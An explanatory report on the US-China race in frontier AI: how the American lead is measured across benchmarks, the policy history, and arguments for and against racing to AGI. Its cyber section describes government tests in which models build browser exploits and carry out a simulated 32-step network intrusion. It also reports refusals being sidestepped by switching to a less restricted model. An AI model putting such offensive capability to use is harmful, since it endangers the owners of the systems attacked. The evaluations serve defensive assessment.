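# The US-China race in frontier AI: whether it is worth matching, and what race talk does

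## What the race is, and what it means to match it

The US-China AI race is the common name for the rivalry between the United States and China over who builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Companies do most of the building, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, but both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Governments elsewhere hear that a country that doesn't keep up will fall behind in wealth and security. Keeping up is very expensive. Whether it is worth the money depends a good deal on what sort of contest this is, which people already assume when they call it a "race".

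### Models, chips and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A program that only plays chess does not count because it is not general-purpose, and last year's best model no longer counts if newer ones are far more capable.

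A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer likelier. This repeats over trillions of fragments. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each fragment. A hypothetical but realistic model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would therefore need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 950 years on one specialised chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about five weeks on ten thousand of them.

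This is why compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, strongly influences who can be at the frontier. A new laboratory can read published methods and gather text from the internet, but it has to buy or rent the ten thousand chips, plus more for failed experiments and for serving customers. The supply chain for these chips is also very narrow. Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs writes in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that almost all the machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch firm, one company in Taiwan makes most of the chips, and a few American cloud companies dominate the world's stock of computing power.

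Compute is not quite everything, because a country with weaker chips can link more of them together or make up for the shortfall with better software, as James Lewis points out in an essay for the think tank CEPA. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* offers some evidence for the software route. The Beijing start-up says changes in design and training made its newest model about 2.5 times as efficient as an earlier one at turning compute into capability. But such an improvement helps a rival with more chips just as much, once the rival learns of it.

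Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. Anyone with the necessary hardware may download, adapt and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, without asking the developer. Running one can require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of about twenty top-end Nvidia chips, though that is a tiny fraction of what training required. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them.

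Secrecy only partly protects a model, because a competitor can train a weaker model to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. The competitor then benefits from development that another firm paid for. Firms routinely distill their own models, but they object when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

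Governments can control chips more easily than ideas. The United States has tried to slow China down mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

### From the 2017 plan to the Washington summit

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders in English. The plan called for China to be in step with the advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a first-mover advantage. It also listed original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips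 among the things China lacked.

The American controls of 7 October 2022 targeted the last of these. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips, for parts going into Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to Chinese factories that could make logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial". The rules also covered certain products made outside the United States and restricted the help that American citizens could give.

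Officials justified all this mainly on military and human-rights grounds, though one of them also cited China's goal of AI leadership by 2030. At a public briefing a week later, the bureau tied the rules to a wider aim, set out by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). A government could, at least in principle, finish the job of keeping chips out of missiles, but this wider aim has no end point because a lead can always be larger.

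In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than similar American models and shook stock markets around the world. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers and so uses extra compute each time it is run. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and had said little about how it worked. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that o1's release was enough to reveal the important fact, that the approach worked at scale, and that competitors then knew where to put their effort.

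The Trump administration published its own plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its first sentence says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the policy as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The plan's measures include lighter regulation, faster permits for chip factories and energy projects, tighter enforcement of chip controls, and encouragement for open-weight models.

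A year later Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which it called the first open model of that size. The company conceded K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It promised to publish the weights within days and did, as the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported in *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). One widely used ranking placed K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

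By then the two governments were also talking. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again at the White House on 24 September. That meeting launched the dialogue but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The only concrete AI outcome reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) is a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

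### What would count as winning

A race has a finish line, and coming a close second is still losing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point in a footnote by remarking that "there is no GDP race". Every government would like a larger national income, and many compare theirs with their neighbours', but there is no level of GDP at which one country has won and the others' growth stops mattering.

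A race in this strict sense needs a finish line. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see only one clear candidate, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Such a lead is usually expected to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. On their definition, an actor races to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI primarily to get there before anyone else. A country can therefore invest heavily in AI without racing. An actor that is racing will resist rules that slow it down and will try to slow its competitors. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, despite the talk of one.

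That definition is close to an all-out race policy, which puts being first ahead of safety, cost and agreement with the rival. It is narrower than ordinary race talk, the public argument that AI development is a contest between nations that must be won. Politicians can say "race" and mean little more than that they want their own companies to do well.

The White House plan implies a finish line, since it promises victory "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson answer that the space race had a clear endpoint, planting a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. They argue that weapons and digital technologies spread to other countries able to build them, so a lead brings only a temporary advantage. The only lasting way to win would be to use the lead to cripple the other side permanently, by conquest or by a threat it could not resist. If that is the plan, they write, the public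 should be told openly.

This argument is strongest for ideas, and the four months between o1 and R1 are a good example. It is weaker for hardware. Arbel and Tokson name chip-printing machines and stealth aircraft as fields where a lead has lasted for decades, because it rests on factories and on know-how that nobody can download. Frontier AI needs both ideas that spread easily and hardware that is hard to copy. They also allow that AI able to improve itself might compound a lead quickly, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to let others catch up. So "there is no finish line" is partly a forecast about the technology. Showing that the Moon is a poor comparison won't persuade someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage from AGI to stop using the word "race".

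If the forecast is right, the civilian side of the race is open-ended economic competition. Companies and countries gain and lose ground, customers switch to whatever is cheaper or more reliable, and whoever is second this year could lead the next. Lewis expects the winners, if there are any, to be the countries best at creating and absorbing new technology. That makes diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, important, and a country can do it well with models built elsewhere.

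An arms race is different. Lewis traces it from the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors in the late nineteenth century, through the rearmament of the 1930s, to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. In each case one side built weapons, the others responded by building their own, and anybody could count the battleships or missiles. Each side's response to the other's last move drives an arms race. It need not have a finish line, so it can run for decades.

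Lewis denies that AI competition fits the pattern, since AI is a software tool, "not easily made lethal", and private firms build it for profit. His point about private firms holds up better than his point about lethality. Späth describes how an American military system running on Anthropic's Claude helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026, and how Ukrainian drones lock on to targets by themselves. With a great power already using a commercial frontier model in war, the military part of the rivalry looks more like an arms race than Lewis allows. That doesn't mean anyone can count AI strength like battleships, and Lewis is right that a careful selection from the many available statistics can support almost any story about who is ahead.

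These distinctions affect how much it is worth spending to match a rival. Matching means spending what is needed to have models as capable as the best in the world at the same date. Suppose a country stays three months behind instead. If a decisive strategic advantage goes to whoever arrives first, the country could lose everything, and its spending may have achieved very little. In economic competition, it has most of what it wanted, because its firms are using only slightly older tools. In an arms race, the value of coming close depends on whether three months of model progress would let the rival defeat the country's forces, and that depends on weapons and defences as much as on models.

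### Who has to decide whether to pay

The United States is ahead, so its question is whether staying ahead is worth what it takes. Most of the money for American data centres comes from companies and their investors, who have commercial reasons to spend it whatever China does. In the name of the race, the government also gives up regulation, forbids some sales to China, and puts public effort into power and permits. The case for these measures has to rest on what the extra lead is worth, since the companies would presumably have built a good deal anyway.

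China must decide whether catching up is worth the spending. As a follower, it can copy what has been shown to work, learn from published research and distil stronger models, so it need not repeat every expensive experiment. But American chip controls make each further step more expensive. China could also stay a little behind and spend much less, which may be attractive if the race has no finish line but is dangerous if it has one.

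Every other country has to decide whether to pay to join the race. These countries include the middle powers, which have real economic or technical weight but cannot build frontier models on the American or Chinese scale, and many states with far less. Späth argues that they are in a separate contest. He thinks AI is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and that coming second is a loss that grows over time. (Arbel and Tokson would dispute that.) For other states, he thinks independent control of every layer, from chips to models, is close to impossible at any price. They can choose whom to depend on and bargain over the terms. They can also adapt open-weight models well enough to do most of what a state wants.

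A lead might therefore be worth its cost to the United States while an attempt to match it would be a waste for France or Japan. An argument that persuades Washington does not apply to Paris or Tokyo just because the contest is called a race. Späth acknowledges that the cheaper course also has a weakness. It relies on open models continuing to follow the frontier closely, as they have for the last few years, and nothing guarantees that they will. If the leading companies found a way to stop distillation, states that had built their plans on open models could fall far behind the frontier.

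## How far the United States is ahead

A lead in AI can be measured as a difference in score or a length of time, and the two can give very different impressions. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind the best American ones in October. In May, a US government laboratory had estimated that the strongest Chinese model it tested was about eight months behind. Chinese companies released better models between May and October, but much of the difference between the two estimates comes from how the lead was measured.

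### Votes and percentages

One way to compare models is to ask people which answers they prefer. On the website Arena, visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used these ratings to compare the two countries. In March the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, and Stanford judged that the gap had "effectively closed".

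Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful on this scale. A model that is d points ahead of another should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). For a 39-point lead, that probability is 0.556, so the American model wins about 56 of every 100 votes, compared with 50 if the two models were equal. Most visitors would struggle to notice the difference in daily use.

China Daily repeats Stanford's description of the same gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That number means very little because the scale has no true zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing a single predicted vote, and the gap would become 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8.4 percent. (Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C is the same mistake.)

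The 56 percent result is real, but it covers only the questions that visitors happen to ask. If both models can write a decent letter, people vote on style. Few visitors bring a problem that only one of the two models can solve, and even fewer could tell which one had solved it.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also expresses the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's figure was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The figure of about 3 percent followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. These percentages appear to come from benchmarks, sets of test problems with checkable answers.

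A 3 percent gap between benchmark scores is hard to interpret, even though the scores have a true zero. If one model solves 97 problems out of 100 and another solves 94, the second is about 3 percent behind but makes twice as many mistakes. If they solve 33 and 32, the gap is also about 3 percent, but it could be luck. The fall from 9 percent to 3 is good evidence that Chinese models improved quickly on these tests. It is weaker evidence about the gap at the frontier, because the gap on any fixed test shrinks as both sides approach a perfect score.

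### Months on Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model uses the scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is, how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, and how capable each AI model is. Doing well on a hard benchmark therefore raises an AI model's rating even if every rival matches it on the easy ones. This scale also has an arbitrary zero, so expressing one score as a percentage of another is meaningless.

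Epoch AI measures the American lead in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds how long it has been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. American companies have made every model at the frontier since 2023. Up to around the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

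Later scores, which Epoch AI took from the index on 1 September 2026, allow the same lag calculation for Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 scored 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. The first American model to reach K3's level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released on 5 March and scored 158.6. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it was 4.4 months behind.

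One day earlier the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points, and by the same rule it was 7.1 months behind. The Chinese lag therefore fell by nearly three months overnight. It then grew again because no higher-scoring Chinese model entered the index, reaching 5.9 months by 1 September. Any lag measured this way drops when a Chinese company releases a strong model and rises by a day every day until the next one, so articles written in launch week report it at its lowest.

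Those scores are also fairly uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, wide enough to move the matching date by months.

In July, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) reached a similar result from preliminary scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The longer figure counts from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, the American record-holder that K3 had passed, and the shorter one from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which K3 had not matched.

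All these backward-looking lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Someone who plans to rely on the follower may care more about how long it will take to reach the leader's current position. scaling01 extended the trend lines and projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in March 2027. That delay of eleven months, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen, is about twice the backward-looking lag, though one strong Chinese release could prove the forecast wrong.

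### Why eight points can be four months or seven

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The best open model was eight points behind on average, which Epoch interpreted as a four-month lag. But Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

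Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for ties. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is generous because an open model that is probably worse can still count. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

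The remainder comes mostly from rounding and the frontier's uneven progress. Dividing by 14 assumes that the frontier rises a little every day, but it jumps whenever a company releases a better model. On 28 May the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points on the scores Epoch used then, and the closed leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. At the average rate of progress, that gap equals 6.6 months. But the first American model to reach K2.6's level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, 6.3 months before 28 May.

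Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long open models take to match a given closed one, while four months is when Epoch can no longer rule out that they have matched it. Either figure is also a rough guide to the American lead, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch thinks the four-month figure may be too low, for reasons that also affect the comparison between countries.

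### The American government's tests

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It had committed to the benchmarks before seeing results, and two of them were not public. The centre has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

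CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. Each model has a capability θ, each problem has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts capability to an Elo-like scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the problems that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. Stanford's 39-point gap changes the odds of winning a vote by a factor of only 1.25. Its scale uses almost the same arithmetic but measures which answers visitors preferred rather than success on difficult problems.

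CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI's scores for both models show where the gap is. All the scores are percentages, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's security score from a sample of the problems.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
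|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another computer language (PortBench, not public) | 78 | 42 | 44 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 71 | 39 | 32 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 75 | 74 |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 75 | 74 |
| School competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 98 | 96 |

The near-tie in mathematics is not very informative, since all three models are close to full marks. GPT-5.5 leads by six or seven points on the public software test and by about 35 on the one that no developer could have practised on. Practice may not explain all of the difference between these leads, because the tasks also differ.

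CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to be ahead, so readers may reasonably discount its findings a little. The findings are more credible because CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Chinese estimates of the lead are shorter. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough.

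### Kimi K3 and the joint test

K3 is the clearest example of how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Using Epoch's index, scaling01 found a lag more than three times as long.

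Britain's AI Security Institute estimated how far open models trail the frontier in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute had found that they were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. By summer 2026, it put GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks and a little under seven months behind in simulated network attacks. But it warned that these results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

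*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's launch, used two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, covers 41 recent security holes in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is told where a hole is and has to build an attack that exploits it. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses.

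The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a study of cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 did not reach the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code, on any of the 41 security holes. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

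The second test, called The Last Ones, was a planned 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

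Completing the simulated network attack even once is a considerable achievement for a model that anyone can download. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had a way in. But the simulated network was easier than a real one, because it had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it.

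The institutes called their results preliminary, including the 44-point gap on ExploitBench, the only benchmark they had for K3's overall cyber rating. In CAISI's report two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38 and Mythos Preview 57. The set-ups may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in that report and 24 percent in the joint test. Even so, K3 was much closer to the American models of April and May than to the newest ones, so much of the gap had opened within a few months.

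A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the general picture. Irregular reports that K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models, but had no confirmed success on the company's hardest set of problems.

The joint test also measured the American models in a form that ordinary customers can't buy, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards that normally block many hacking requests. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This difference has affected defenders too. The software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

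### What public scores miss

Developers know which benchmarks journalists and customers look at, and they can train towards them. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse relative to closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched American models about two months old on DeepSeek's selection of tests but only one about eight months old on CAISI's. Training towards benchmarks makes the American lead look smaller than it is, though American companies have the same incentive.

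Companies also keep models to themselves. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close partly because American companies were holding back their strongest systems. Counting unreleased models changes the backward-looking lag only slightly. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February. If the American frontier passed K3's level on that day instead of 5 March, K3's lag grows from 4.4 months to 4.7. The difference in score can grow much more, because an unreleased model may score far above any released one. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks that American companies test for longer before release, which could conceal perhaps another month of their lead.

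The gap also varies by subject. Chinese models come closest in coding, and the evidence for this is no longer only their developers' claims. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on an independent benchmark of difficult software projects. The gap was larger in research-level mathematics. According to scaling01, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. The general indexes therefore understate how far along a country is if it mainly wants help writing software, and overstate it if the country needs advanced mathematics or cyber weapons.

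Evidence from the autumn is mixed. Bloomberg's 3 percent figure suggests a shrinking gap, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. That forecast would put the lag near the top of its recent range, but still below the 14 months of 2024. The 2026 measurements best fit a lag of four to eight months in the general ability of released models. A government that downloaded K3 when Moonshot published the weights in late July got a model roughly as capable as the best American models in February, but considerably less capable at breaking into computers.

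## The argument that not racing means falling behind

Being four to eight months behind would hardly matter in most industries. People who want the United States to race think AI will be different, because they expect it to become far more powerful within years and to let the country that controls it then dominate the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's version of this view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

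### The case in its advocates' words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. He expects it to arrive soon after AI can do AI research, because each model would then help build a better one, a process known as an intelligence explosion. He expects superintelligent systems to speed up weapons research too, and produce a century of military progress in less than ten years.

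Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If military technology advances ten times as fast as before, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years at the old pace. A lead of four to eight months would then equal about three to seven years, much less than the coalition had over Iraq. He adds that months might still be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

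Unlike Iraq, though, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Nobody can settle this yet, but the case for racing depends on Aschenbrenner being right, because the US would not dominate China if China could still destroy Washington.

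He did not consider the American lead safe. He thought Chinese models in 2024 were at best as good as those from second-tier American laboratories. But China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, it could make adequate chips, and it could steal algorithms or finished weights from poorly guarded American companies.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a milder version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would pressure other countries with its military superiority and offer those that supported it a share in the benefits of AI. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand. Three months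 later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he suggested that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites both essays, along with Aschenbrenner's, in describing what it calls the dominance doctrine.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). A freelance journalist called the evidence for this "threadbare" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, which also reproduces the Commission's definition of AGI. The definition begins with systems as good as humans in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".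 These are quite different levels of ability, and Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison is about the higher one.

### Four premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, reconstruct the argument from four premises:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. An actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
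4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage: technological and other advantages great enough for the holder to "achieve complete world domination". Even the United States, which has the strongest armed forces in the world, doesn't meet this standard. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a country could have such an advantage without using it.

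The premise about timing has become easier to accept since Aschenbrenner wrote. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within ten years, and that a few think it is already here. (If those few are right, AGI evidently doesn't bring world domination by itself.)

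The argument depends mostly on the decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe the steps to it. First, AI takes over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, and shuts down every rival programme by using them or threatening to. Every step has to work, and the leader has to keep control of its own AI throughout.

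Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI capability gives its owner this power over everyone one level below. In their example, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first would then be worth little unless the lead were large, and it is unclear whether anyone could get far ahead of a rival that steals models or sabotages data centres.

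If a decisive advantage is available, self-interest is reason enough for a country to want to keep it from its rival. The argument that the United States ought to win for the world's sake also depends on American domination being much better for everyone else than Chinese domination. Aschenbrenner claims that it would be. He fears that no coup or revolt could ever remove a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States. These arguments give a middle power a reason to care who wins, but not to pay to match the leaders, because spending on a race it can't win would not change who gets the advantage.

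Aschenbrenner forecast what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, and he recommended planning on the assumption that it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not see China racing toward AGI, but they warn that an American race could persuade it to start.

### A lead as time for safety work

Aschenbrenner also argues that the dangers of AI are a reason to race. He expects developers to have trouble with alignment, or getting an AI system to act as they intend, and expects the problems to be worst in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country two months ahead would have no time to stop and solve them, but one two years ahead could use part of its lead to do so, perhaps by pausing for six months or moving much of its compute to safety research. Once its victory was certain, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the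 benefits in return for limits on the technology. He thinks any earlier treaty would be unstable, since a country that gained a few months by cheating might win everything.

This is a good argument for having a lead but a weaker one for an all-out race, because a country can only use its lead for safety if it stops putting first place ahead of safety. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would also use up most or all of a lead of four to eight months. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumes the American government would want to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. His argument also depends on China not attacking American data centres as the United States pulls ahead, although he expects a strong temptation to strike first.

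A related argument is that slowing down would gain little, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

### Winning as market share

Alongside its talk of dominance, the White House plan of July 2025 makes a different argument, that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. The Commerce and State Departments are to help companies sell allies whole packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, according to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the plan came out, is most closely associated with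 this commercial version of the race, in which winning means that the world runs on American technology.

This argument doesn't depend on any of the four premises about AGI. Even if AGI turned out to be impossible, businesses and governments would still buy chips and models, and American companies would still rather make the sale than leave it to Huawei or Alibaba. No market share amounts to world domination, so the question of who should hold such power doesn't arise. As for motives, the argument assumes only that Chinese competitors want customers.

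The commercial version does assume that customers will find it hard to switch after building on one country's technology, and that the supplier will gain something lasting from this, such as profits, control over technical standards, or leverage in a dispute. Open-weight models make it harder to lock customers in, since a customer can run a Chinese model on American chips. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also finds that no government or company has a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

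The two versions imply opposite policies on selling chips to China. Someone who expects AGI to determine who dominates the world should want to keep every advanced chip out of Chinese hands, while someone concerned with market share may prefer Chinese companies to depend on American hardware. Rendall and colleagues treat Washington's decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that it has not been racing consistently. They are right if the race is to AGI, but the sales make sense as part of a commercial strategy.

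The two countries also have much less reason to agree to stop. If both sell better models every year, both may be better off than if neither did. The race to AGI is supposed to be a trap because both countries would end up worse off than if neither had raced.

### If we stop, they win

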